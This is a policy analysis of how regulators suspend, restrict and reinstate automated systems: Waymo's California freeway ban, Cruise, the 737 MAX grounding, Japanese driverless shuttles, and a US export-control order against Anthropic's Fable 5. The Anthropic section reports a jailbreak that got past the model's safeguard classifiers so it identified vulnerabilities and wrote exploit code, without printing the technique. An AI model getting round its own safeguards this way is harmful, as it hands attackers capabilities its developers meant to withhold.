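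| Shorter hours | The cars misread crowds when bars close | Crowds also gather at other times |
| A test driver or support worker in the car | The cars stop for no reason, and a person could restart them | The person may react too late to a more dangerous fault |

The list is open-ended, so the DMV could also lower a fleet's top speed, for example. It can combine several measures, and it can impose any of them immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Section 228.22 does not require the DMV to try a restriction before it suspends a permit.

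### Graduated sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes the best-known argument for mild sanctions. It proposes that regulators arrange their sanctions in a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base because regulators should use it most often. Warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence come above it, and revocation is at the top. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't cooperate, and moves back down once it does.

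Ayres and Braithwaite argued that starting gently and escalating works because companies have mixed motives, which a regulator can't easily see in advance. If the regulator punishes a company that was trying to comply, the managers may become resentful and share less information. If it only reasons with a company that breaks rules whenever that is profitable, the company will take advantage. Escalation lets it deal with both kinds of company. The regulator may seldom need to revoke a licence, but the possibility gives companies a reason to cooperate earlier.

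They also warned against giving a regulator only a drastic sanction. Closing a business does so much damage that officials can rarely justify it, and companies know this. The DMV's record partly fits this warning. In August 2023 it negotiated a cut in Cruise's fleet instead of suspending the company's permits. But it had suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit after a crash that hurt nobody, perhaps because the suspension affected only ten test cars.

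The main worry about milder tools is that a regulator may never suspend a permit. A restriction is nearly always easier to defend than a suspension, since fewer passengers complain and the company has less reason to sue. Officials can respond to each new incident by adding another restriction, and a company that expects this may come to treat restrictions as a routine part of doing business.

Gradual escalation can also be too slow. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky argued in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that it is unsuitable where there is a serious risk of catastrophic or irreversible harm, because the harm may happen before the regulator has worked out how severe its response needs to be. California's rules address this objection by letting the DMV start with a suspension, but the first worry remains because the rules don't specify when repeated restrictions should lead to one.

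### From the first freeway rides to the November order

Waymo had driven on California's freeways for years before it offered the public rides on them, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Most of the April to June dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for which Waymo supplied the information. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) gives the November dates.

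| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Waymo's cars enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's field safety committee restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
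| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides return, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV's order takes effect |
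| 17 November | The order becomes public |

Waymo's cars returned to freeways about a month before they carried public passengers there again. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that freeway rides in Los Angeles, Miami and the Bay Area would follow those in Phoenix "soon".

### The defect and the repair that failed

The recall report describes two faults, which could occur separately or together. The software might not recognise a freeway construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. For example, if a car detected debris in its lane while cones closed off the next one, it might treat the debris as the greater danger, drive between the cones and continue at speed towards road workers.

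In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them. In the Bay Area a month later, the cars left the adjacent lane and drove between cones. A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and enabled its remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered one.

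The US 101 incursions showed that these changes were not enough. The public statements from Waymo and the DMV don't explain whether the old faults remained or the cars failed in a new way. The repair may not have covered the I-280 incident. According to NHTSA, the new software improved how a car responded to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police on I-280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

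Calculating a useful failure rate from the three failures between late July and 5 November would require Waymo to publish how often its cars met a closed freeway lane. Waymo said in May that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have passed about a million over the period, but the figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets, and most of the zones may have been small roadworks that the cars passed at low speed.

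### Whether the May pause was voluntary

Waymo said it had limited its freeway operations voluntarily in May and had told state and federal regulators, according to SelfDrivingCars360's *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones*. In November, however, the DMV said the new incursions had happened despite a "prior restriction" that followed the events of 18 May. This could mean the DMV had already restricted Waymo's permits once.

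Most of the evidence favours Waymo's account. The recall report attributes the May restriction to Waymo's own committee, and NHTSA (2026) also wrote that Waymo had restricted freeway driving, though the agency may have relied on what the company told it. The pause also covered Phoenix and Miami, where the DMV has no authority. The DMV's statement doesn't identify who imposed the earlier restriction, and its wording is consistent with Waymo having done so.

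The California State Assembly paper also suggests that the DMV did not formally restrict Waymo. It covers the DMV's new powers and dates from three weeks after the Bay Area incursions, but it doesn't mention the DMV using them against Waymo. This omission is only modest evidence, because the paper has errors about earlier orders. But a formal restriction would also have required the DMV to decide when to lift it, and neither the DMV nor Waymo has publicly mentioned such a decision.

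The pause was therefore most likely voluntary, meaning that Waymo was not under a formal order. The DMV may still have pressed for the pause privately, as it had with Cruise. Waymo also knew that the DMV could now impose a freeway ban immediately, so it had a good reason to act first.

Because the pause was voluntary, Waymo could decide when its cars were ready to return. It began putting them back on freeways nine days after it started installing the software. If the DMV had issued a formal restriction in May, Waymo would have had to satisfy the department before resuming driverless freeway trips in California. The DMV might have accepted the same evidence and made the same mistake, but it could at least have asked how Waymo had tested the repair. The seven incursions in one day gave the DMV a strong case for making the pause binding.

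### The November order and Waymo's reply

The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits and applies to every freeway in California. The DMV found that driverless freeway operation was an imminent hazard because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that freeway service can't resume until Waymo shows that its cars recognise and react safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and anything else in their operational design domain. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

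The DMV acted six days after the US 101 incursions, compared with 22 days in both the Pony.ai and Cruise cases. The milder measure may have been easier to impose quickly, though the DMV also knew much more about this fault before November than it had about Cruise's.

The public learned of the order six days after it took effect. California requires a company to tell the owners of its vehicles about a restriction and the reason for it, but Waymo owns its robotaxis, so this rule didn't help passengers or road crews. The DMV should have to publish at least a summary of an immediate order on the day it issues one.

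Waymo replied that the US 101 events had caused no collisions or injuries. This is relevant, but it doesn't answer the DMV's finding, which is about what is likely to happen next. The recall report mentions no collisions in the 13 earlier incursions either. Even if all 16 ended without one, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision per incursion is below about 17%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The evidence is even weaker than this because several cars entered closures on the same day, and their outcomes were probably not independent.

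The company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That description is hard to accept for the construction zones, since Waymo had told the federal government that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. It is more plausible for the police encounter, which may have had a different cause.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's order thus had a national effect without national authority, but Waymo can resume freeway rides in the other states whenever it likes, unless regulators there object.

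The DMV had given no timeline for a decision when the order became public. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that it had lifted the restriction.

### A freeway ban or a full suspension

The freeway ban fitted the known fault well because every construction-zone incursion that Waymo and the DMV described happened on a freeway. The ban removed a whole class of dangerous situations, whereas the cut in Cruise's fleet only made dangerous situations less frequent. It was also easy for Waymo to carry out and for outsiders to check.

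A full suspension would have prevented little additional harm of this kind and would have had much greater drawbacks. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets alone across its markets, of which California is one of the largest. Judging by the evidence on crash rates, many of those passengers would probably have been less safe with a human driver. Some will have longer trips under the freeway ban, and a few may choose another service, but nearly all can still travel.

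The DMV could have chosen an even narrower restriction. It could have required Waymo to avoid freeways with planned closures, but that would have depended on complete and timely information about roadworks, which Waymo had already tried to improve twice. It could have banned freeway driving at night, when crews often close lanes, but workers would still have been at risk during the day. A rule requiring the cars to avoid construction zones would have relied on the same software that had failed to recognise them. The freeway ban was probably the narrowest order that didn't depend on the software or a perfect list of closures.

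A better argument is that the order was too narrow. The recalled cars also drive on city streets, where they meet cones, road crews and police. If they don't reliably recognise these on a freeway, they may not do so on city streets either. Crashes at lower speeds are less severe, since a car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25, but a worker on foot can die at either speed. The DMV should therefore ask Waymo for evidence from city streets too, even though the order leaves them open.

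That possibility did not justify stopping the whole service in November. Waymo's record on surface streets is strong, and the DMV cited no similar run of failures there. The DMV also did not accuse Waymo of misleading it, whereas that accusation was the main reason a narrow order would have been inadequate for Cruise.

The DMV's restraint will be harder to defend if the cars fail again. The DMV could reduce the risk of adding one restriction after another by telling Waymo in advance what would lead to a suspension, such as cars repeatedly entering closed lanes on city streets or evidence that Waymo had withheld an incident.

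## Deciding when operation may resume

Waymo alone decided in June 2026 that its repair was good enough for the freeways, and within five months its cars were driving into closures again. The next decision belongs to the DMV. A regulator in that position has five questions to answer:

- Did the investigators find the cause?
- Does the repair remove it?
- Did the repair create new faults?
- Can the regulator rely on the company's reports?
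- What will the regulator watch after operation resumes, and what would make it stop the system again?

A strong answer to one question can't make up for a weak answer to another. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, which would have required it to restore the DMV's trust as well as repair its software.

Sometimes engineers cannot reproduce a fault. In May 2026 an automated bus in the Japanese city of Komatsu, with a driver at the wheel and no passengers, turned too wide and scraped a kerb. Komatsu City (2026) reported that the wheels had not turned as far as the driving system commanded. Engineers repeated the manoeuvre at the depot and at the scene but could not reproduce the fault. They found nothing wrong with the other steering parts, so they attributed it to the steering unit that the bus uses only in automated mode. The city replaced the unit and added a monitor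 that stops the bus if the commanded and actual steering angles differ too much. The monitor is more reassuring than the replacement because it should work even if the diagnosis is wrong.

### California's old and new wording

California changed its test for reinstatement in April 2026. The old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, kept a company's cars off the road until the DMV verified that the company had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies" or complied with the recall that led to the order. Under § 228.24(c) of the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV instead verifies that the company has described how it addressed the deficiencies. The DMV must lift the order once it is satisfied that the company has addressed them.

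The new rule improves on the old one in some respects. The old rule did not expressly oblige the DMV to lift anything. The new one also refers to "alleged" deficiencies, so a company can show that it has dealt with a problem without conceding that the DMV was right. And completing a recall is no longer enough by itself, which looks wise after Waymo's June software, a recall remedy, failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

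Read literally, the new rule ends the company's duty to keep its cars off the road once the DMV has verified the description of the repair, which could happen before the DMV is satisfied that the repair works. The old rule avoided this gap by also requiring the DMV to have lifted the suspension. If a company relied on that reading, the DMV would reply that a company can't operate under a suspended permit, and it would probably win. Still, anyone borrowing the text should state that operation may resume only when the regulator lifts the order in writing.

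Section 228.22(d) requires a company to submit data to have a restriction lifted. Section 228.24(c), which covers suspensions, doesn't mention data, so on paper a company needs better evidence to return to freeways after a restriction than to bring back an entire suspended fleet. The DMV can demand data in both cases by refusing to be satisfied without it.

The California DMV has wide discretion over everything else. Its rules don't define "satisfaction", specify any tests, require an outside check of the repair or set a deadline for answering a request. If the DMV refuses a request, the company has no clear right to a hearing on the refusal, because § 228.26 limits hearings to the grounds for the original order. The company could go to court, but sending more evidence would often work better.

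### The Boeing 737 MAX

The return of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented reinstatement of an automated control system. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall, they would make the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air gets too high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

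On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, relied on one sensor, which gave a false reading. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser with a switch and let go, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. These movements added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

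The FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018. The crew of that plane's previous flight had handled the same fault by switching off the stabiliser motor, and the FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same. On 7 November it ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, and it also told Boeing to work on the software. Before Boeing had finished, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after satellite data and wreckage had linked the two crashes. Most other major regulators had already grounded it.

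The FAA then identified seven problems.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly | It acts only once each time the angle gets too high |
| Repeated movements could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves the pilots enough control |
| Crews could not manage the failure | Eight new or revised procedures, with extra training |
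| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | A monitor detects wrong commands and shuts them down |
| A repairer had miscalibrated Lion Air's sensor | An extra check after repairs, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft before its return |

The FAA had attributed neither crash to the rare computer fault. Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS activates and resets, but the FAA widened the review as testing went on. Boeing also found that some wires ran too close together to meet the FAA's rules, and had to separate them. A review limited to the immediate cause of the crashes could have missed both problems.

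More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full-time, and it took over 60,000 hours. The FAA made every compliance finding itself, delegating none to Boeing. A board of experts who had played no part in the original certification checked Boeing's repairs. Regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried out the new procedures and training. In August 2020, three months before its decision, the FAA published a draft, the *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

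The FAA also analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of its own. Even if all 4,000 hours had passed without a fault, the rule of three would only put the fault rate below about one in 1,300 hours, a limit far too high for an airliner. The FAA could approve the repair without relying on a count of fault-free hours because testers fed in false sensor readings and simulated computer failures, then checked that the crew could still control the aircraft.

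The FAA lifted its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported that the aircraft could not return to service immediately. Airlines first had to install the changes, test the sensors and train their pilots, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme. FAA inspectors also examined every newly built MAX in person, according to the agency's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

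### What critics said about the MAX decision

In deciding whether the 737 Max could fly again, the FAA was correcting its own mistake. Laris, Aratani and Duncan (2020) reported in *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes* that several investigations had faulted both Boeing and federal regulators for missing fatal flaws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* treats six of the seven problems as places where the original design broke certification rules. If that is right, the FAA had approved an aircraft that broke the agency's own rules. The outside experts made a second mistake less likely, though the FAA still made the final decision.

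Ethiopian investigators had not finished their report when the FAA cleared the aircraft, so the FAA relied on their preliminary and interim findings. This was defensible because the common fault was clear, but the answer to the first of the five questions was still provisional. The public also couldn't check much of the evidence. The passenger group Flyers Rights sued for the technical documents, and in 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the FAA to withhold material that Boeing considered confidential.

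A more serious weakness concerned Boeing's honesty. In January 2021, seven weeks after the grounding ended, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA had reduced its dependence on Boeing by doing more of the checking itself, which is sensible when a company's reports are in doubt, but it could not do that forever. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold it in place. The blowout was unrelated to MCAS, and the software repair appears to have held, but it shows that a regulator can verify a repair thoroughly without resolving wider problems at the company that made it.

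### A driverless cart in Eiheiji

Japan's first driverless passenger service opened in May 2023 in the town of Eiheiji, using a seven-seat cart that travels at up to 12 kilometres per hour. The service needed approval for the vehicle, registration to carry passengers and permission from the prefecture's public safety commission to operate without a driver (Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, 2023).

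On 29 October 2023 the cart hit the pedal of a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt. According to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Joint Meeting Secretariat Materials* (2024), the camera failed to recognise a bicycle without a rider. Other sensors had detected an object, but the software combined their signals with the camera's before deciding whether to brake, to avoid stopping for false alarms such as an oncoming cart. Engineers trained the camera software on pictures of riderless bicycles. They also made the cart brake whenever another sensor detects an obstacle that the camera can't identify.

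This repair could bring back the false alarms the original design was meant to prevent. An unnecessary stop is a nuisance at 12 kilometres per hour, but on a freeway it could cause a rear-end collision. A regulator should therefore ask for the rates of both false stops and missed obstacles before and after a repair like this one.

The service resumed on 16 March 2024, after test runs. The ministry did not report that anyone had suspended a permission. AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* and Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024) describe a suspension of the project or service, not of a permit. The operator most likely stopped the service voluntarily, in consultation with officials.

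The cart stayed out of service for 139 days after touching a pedal, whereas Waymo began returning to freeways 37 days after its cars drove through work zones at speed. A robotaxi company loses far more by waiting than a weekend tourist service does. When the operator chooses the restart date, commercial pressure may affect that choice more than the danger does.

Chinese authorities, by contrast, stopped issuing or honouring permissions more widely. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that they suspended authorisation for months after about a hundred robotaxis went out of control in Wuhan. The cars were Baidu's, but Tessier (2026) described in *Robotaxis en Chine* how another company, Momenta, obtained a test licence in Shenzhen only as the freeze eased. Freezing a whole industry makes sense if its companies share a fault, but otherwise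 it punishes companies that can do nothing to end the freeze.

### How many encounters without a fault

In the earlier example, the software in a fleet of 200 taxis misjudged one turning tram in 2,000, and one mistake in 50 ended in a collision. The company says it has made the fault much rarer. By the rule of three, to support a claim of at most one mistake in N encounters, it needs about 3N encounters without a mistake. The whole fleet meets 800 turning trams a day, and 20 cars with test drivers would meet 80.

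| Claim about the new fault rate | Fault-free encounters needed | Time with 20 test cars | Time with the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 75 days | 7.5 days |
| Below 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | About 2 years | 75 days |
| Below 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | About 20 years | About 2 years |

The DMV might reasonably ask for the standard in the middle row, one mistake in 20,000 encounters. At that rate, the fleet would hit a tram about once every three and a half years, compared with once every 125 days before the repair. One mistake during the test would raise the number of encounters needed from 60,000 to about 95,000.

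Two years with test drivers is too long for most suspensions. The company could instead replay 60,000 recorded encounters through the new software, perhaps in a night. The recordings must exclude any that engineers used to develop the repair, or the result will look better than it should. They should also cover different streets, weather and times of day, since 60,000 encounters at one junction in sunny weather are little evidence of how the software will perform in the rest of the city. A replay can't show how a tram driver would respond if the taxi behaved differently, so the company still needs to do some driving on real roads.

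Fewer encounters are enough to show that a fix works when engineers completely understand the cause of the fault. If a rounding error shuts the system down, they can correct the code and test the exact calculation. It is much harder to inspect a trained model for everything it might mistake for open road, so fixes for recognition faults need more evidence from encounters.

### Ways to resume

Letting the whole fleet return at once restores service soonest and produces evidence fastest. It suits a specific fault whose repair engineers can test directly. But if the repair fails, all 200 taxis will have the fault again.

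A staged return exposes fewer people to a failed repair, but each stage has to test what went wrong. In Komatsu, the repaired bus first carried passengers under manual driving, with automated service due to follow six days later. Those six days could not test the suspect steering unit, which works only in automated mode, although the city had done test runs beforehand.

Another Japanese project chose its stages better. After a collision in Nakatsugawa in October 2024, the technology company running the trial tested its changes on a closed site. According to Aisan Technology (2024), it then resumed adjustment runs on public roads a week after the collision. Aisan Technology announced that public rides would restart six days after that, once the runs had shown that it had solved the problem.

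The Nakatsugawa vehicle had a safety driver, who intervened too late to prevent the collision. The Komatsu bus also had a driver when it hit the kerb, and between the two crashes the FAA had relied on pilots to manage MCAS. Requiring a human on board is therefore a weak safeguard against a fault that develops in seconds. It works better when there is time to react, such as when a car stops and won't restart. The company must also report every takeover, because otherwise a careful driver could hide a failed repair.

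A probation period is a good addition to any of these methods. The regulator lifts the order for a fixed time and states in advance what would lead it to reimpose the order. For the tram fault, it could let the whole fleet return for 30 days, or about 24,000 encounters, and reimpose the suspension at the fifth mistake. A fleet that makes one mistake in 20,000 encounters would have less than a 1% chance of reaching five, while a fleet whose repair had done nothing would have a 99% chance and would reach the fifth in about 12 days on average. There would be roughly a 10% chance that one of those five mistakes caused a collision, so a cautious regulator might start with fewer taxis or allow fewer mistakes.

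The trigger works faster if it counts mistakes rather than collisions. To prevent lenient counting, the regulator should define a mistake before the probation starts and should itself check a sample of the recordings. If the company disputes the count, it should get a hearing within days.

California's rules do not provide for probation. The DMV must lift an order once it is satisfied, and a new immediate order would need its own grounds, such as an imminent hazard. The DMV could get much the same result by replacing a suspension with a restriction to 20 cars, then relaxing the restriction as evidence came in. But an automatic return to suspension would probably need the company's agreement or a change in the rules.

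### Published criteria or case-by-case judgement

If the regulator publishes its criteria, the company knows what to build and outsiders can check whether the regulator is treating competitors alike. Officials can also more easily resist pressure from a company that wants its fleet back or a public that wants it kept off the roads permanently. The California DMV had ordered Cruise only to take "appropriate action", so Cruise could not have known when it had done enough.

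The argument for judgement is that the regulator may have to write the criteria before it understands the problem. If the FAA had promised in March 2019 to lift the grounding once Boeing repaired MCAS, Boeing could have met the terms without fixing the computer fault or the wiring. Companies may also tune a system to pass a published test, so a robotaxi that stops for the cones in the test may still fail to recognise a row of barrels.

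The FAA's approach was a reasonable compromise. It published the problems it wanted Boeing to solve and the result it required for each, but kept the freedom to add more. A regulator could go further by publishing its first list of problems and required results within a month of an order, giving reasons for every later addition, and answering each request for reinstatement by a deadline. It should set numerical requirements where it can count encounters, and keep the test recordings secret.

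The DMV's condition for lifting Waymo's freeway order covers everything in the cars' operational design domain, which is the right aim but too open-ended to test. The DMV should specify how many closed lanes and police traffic breaks the cars must handle without a mistake, how many of those must be on real roads, and how many failures after their return would take them off the freeways again.

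## Government orders that stopped or limited general-purpose AI services

Governments have stopped or limited general-purpose AI services through export controls, internet blocks, privacy law or a private request, since there was usually no permit they could suspend. They still had to decide much the same questions as the California DMV: how much evidence to require, how much of the service to stop and when to let it return.

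The biggest of these interventions began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licences for AI models. Nevertheless, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that has developed since June as a de facto licensing system.

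### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling harmful cybersecurity work.

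Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand. Anthropic now needed a Commerce Department licence to provide either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

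Anthropic had not needed a licence for these models until Lutnick's letter required one. Because the company held no licence, it had to stop serving foreigners immediately, as if the department had suspended an existing permit.

The order would have let American citizens and permanent residents keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. By contrast, the California DMV could close freeways to Waymo and leave streets open because Waymo's cars could already distinguish the two.

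Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That is probably how many people could have used it rather than how many had, since it had been available for only three days. Some of the people who lost access were defending computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to Lutnick that he had taken the best models away from defenders.

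### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department can use a confidential "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

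Neither provision fits the case well. Lawyers at Mayer Brown note that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The military-intelligence rule also concerns named countries, whereas the order applied equally to users in other countries, such as Canada.

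The department can argue that a foreign rival could put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Under the same rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer could, with much effort, work out the source code from it. The order was also prompted by a way around Fable's safeguards, which had little to do with distillation.

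Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that an American legal-technology firm with Canadian developers sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### What evidence the government had

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report and acted on it. On the day of the order, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

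Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason in the letter. According to News Times, he didn't say why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says he warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The accounts are compatible if Lutnick named the type of risk that the law requires but left out the facts behind it. The Harvard Law Review essay supports this reading, noting that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible. By contrast, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it described the crash and the footage it believed Cruise had withheld.

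The seriousness of the jailbreak is also in dispute. Mayer Brown's lawyers, relying on public reporting, write that it unlocked the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploit code. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit code, which its earlier statement had left out, but said that all eight other models it tested on the same task, including older and smaller ones, could write the same code.

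If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers, because they could have got the same help elsewhere. The government has not publicly answered this point. We Got This Covered, citing a Politico report, quotes a White House official as saying the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. That would show that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic accepts, but not that it gave attackers anything new.

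The government could have made a better argument. Only the safeguards separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, and one gap in them made others more likely. Three days after the launch, nobody could rule out more gaps. But outside testers and government officials had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. One narrow gap was therefore fairly weak evidence of a general failure. It might have justified a pause of a few days while experts looked for worse gaps, but the public record does not make clear why the pause had to last almost three weeks.

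Most of that record comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the jailbreak look harmless. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said this kind of assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have changed its assessment, or the department may have relied on somebody else's evaluation or decided that even extraordinarily strong safeguards were not enough, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the evaluation.

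### Whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order

According to Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026), an administration official said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem. Another told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. People close to the company dispute this. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm analysis, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order itself.

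Anthropic therefore seems to have received a request before the order, much as Cruise did when the DMV asked it to halve its fleet in August 2023, although Cruise agreed and Anthropic refused. But the request was made over a few hours with only verbal evidence, which gave Anthropic little chance to answer the case against it. The federal rule that licence holders should normally get written notice and time to fix a problem would not have helped, because Congress exempted export controls from it. The other departments that review export licences might have questioned the evidence, but they did not formally review this order. Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't require such a review.

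The lack of procedure mattered more because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That history doesn't show that the June order was a punishment, but the department had published no criteria it could use to show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

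### How the models came back

On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but there is no sign that it included the criteria for granting one. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him for the factual basis of the order and the criteria for lifting it. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested an answer by 26 June, but there is no public record of one.

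On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing Mythos 5 to return for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic could apply this restriction without shutting out everybody else because it knew which organisations its Mythos customers were. Fable 5 stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards, which is understandable because a vetted security team is easier to supervise than the general public.

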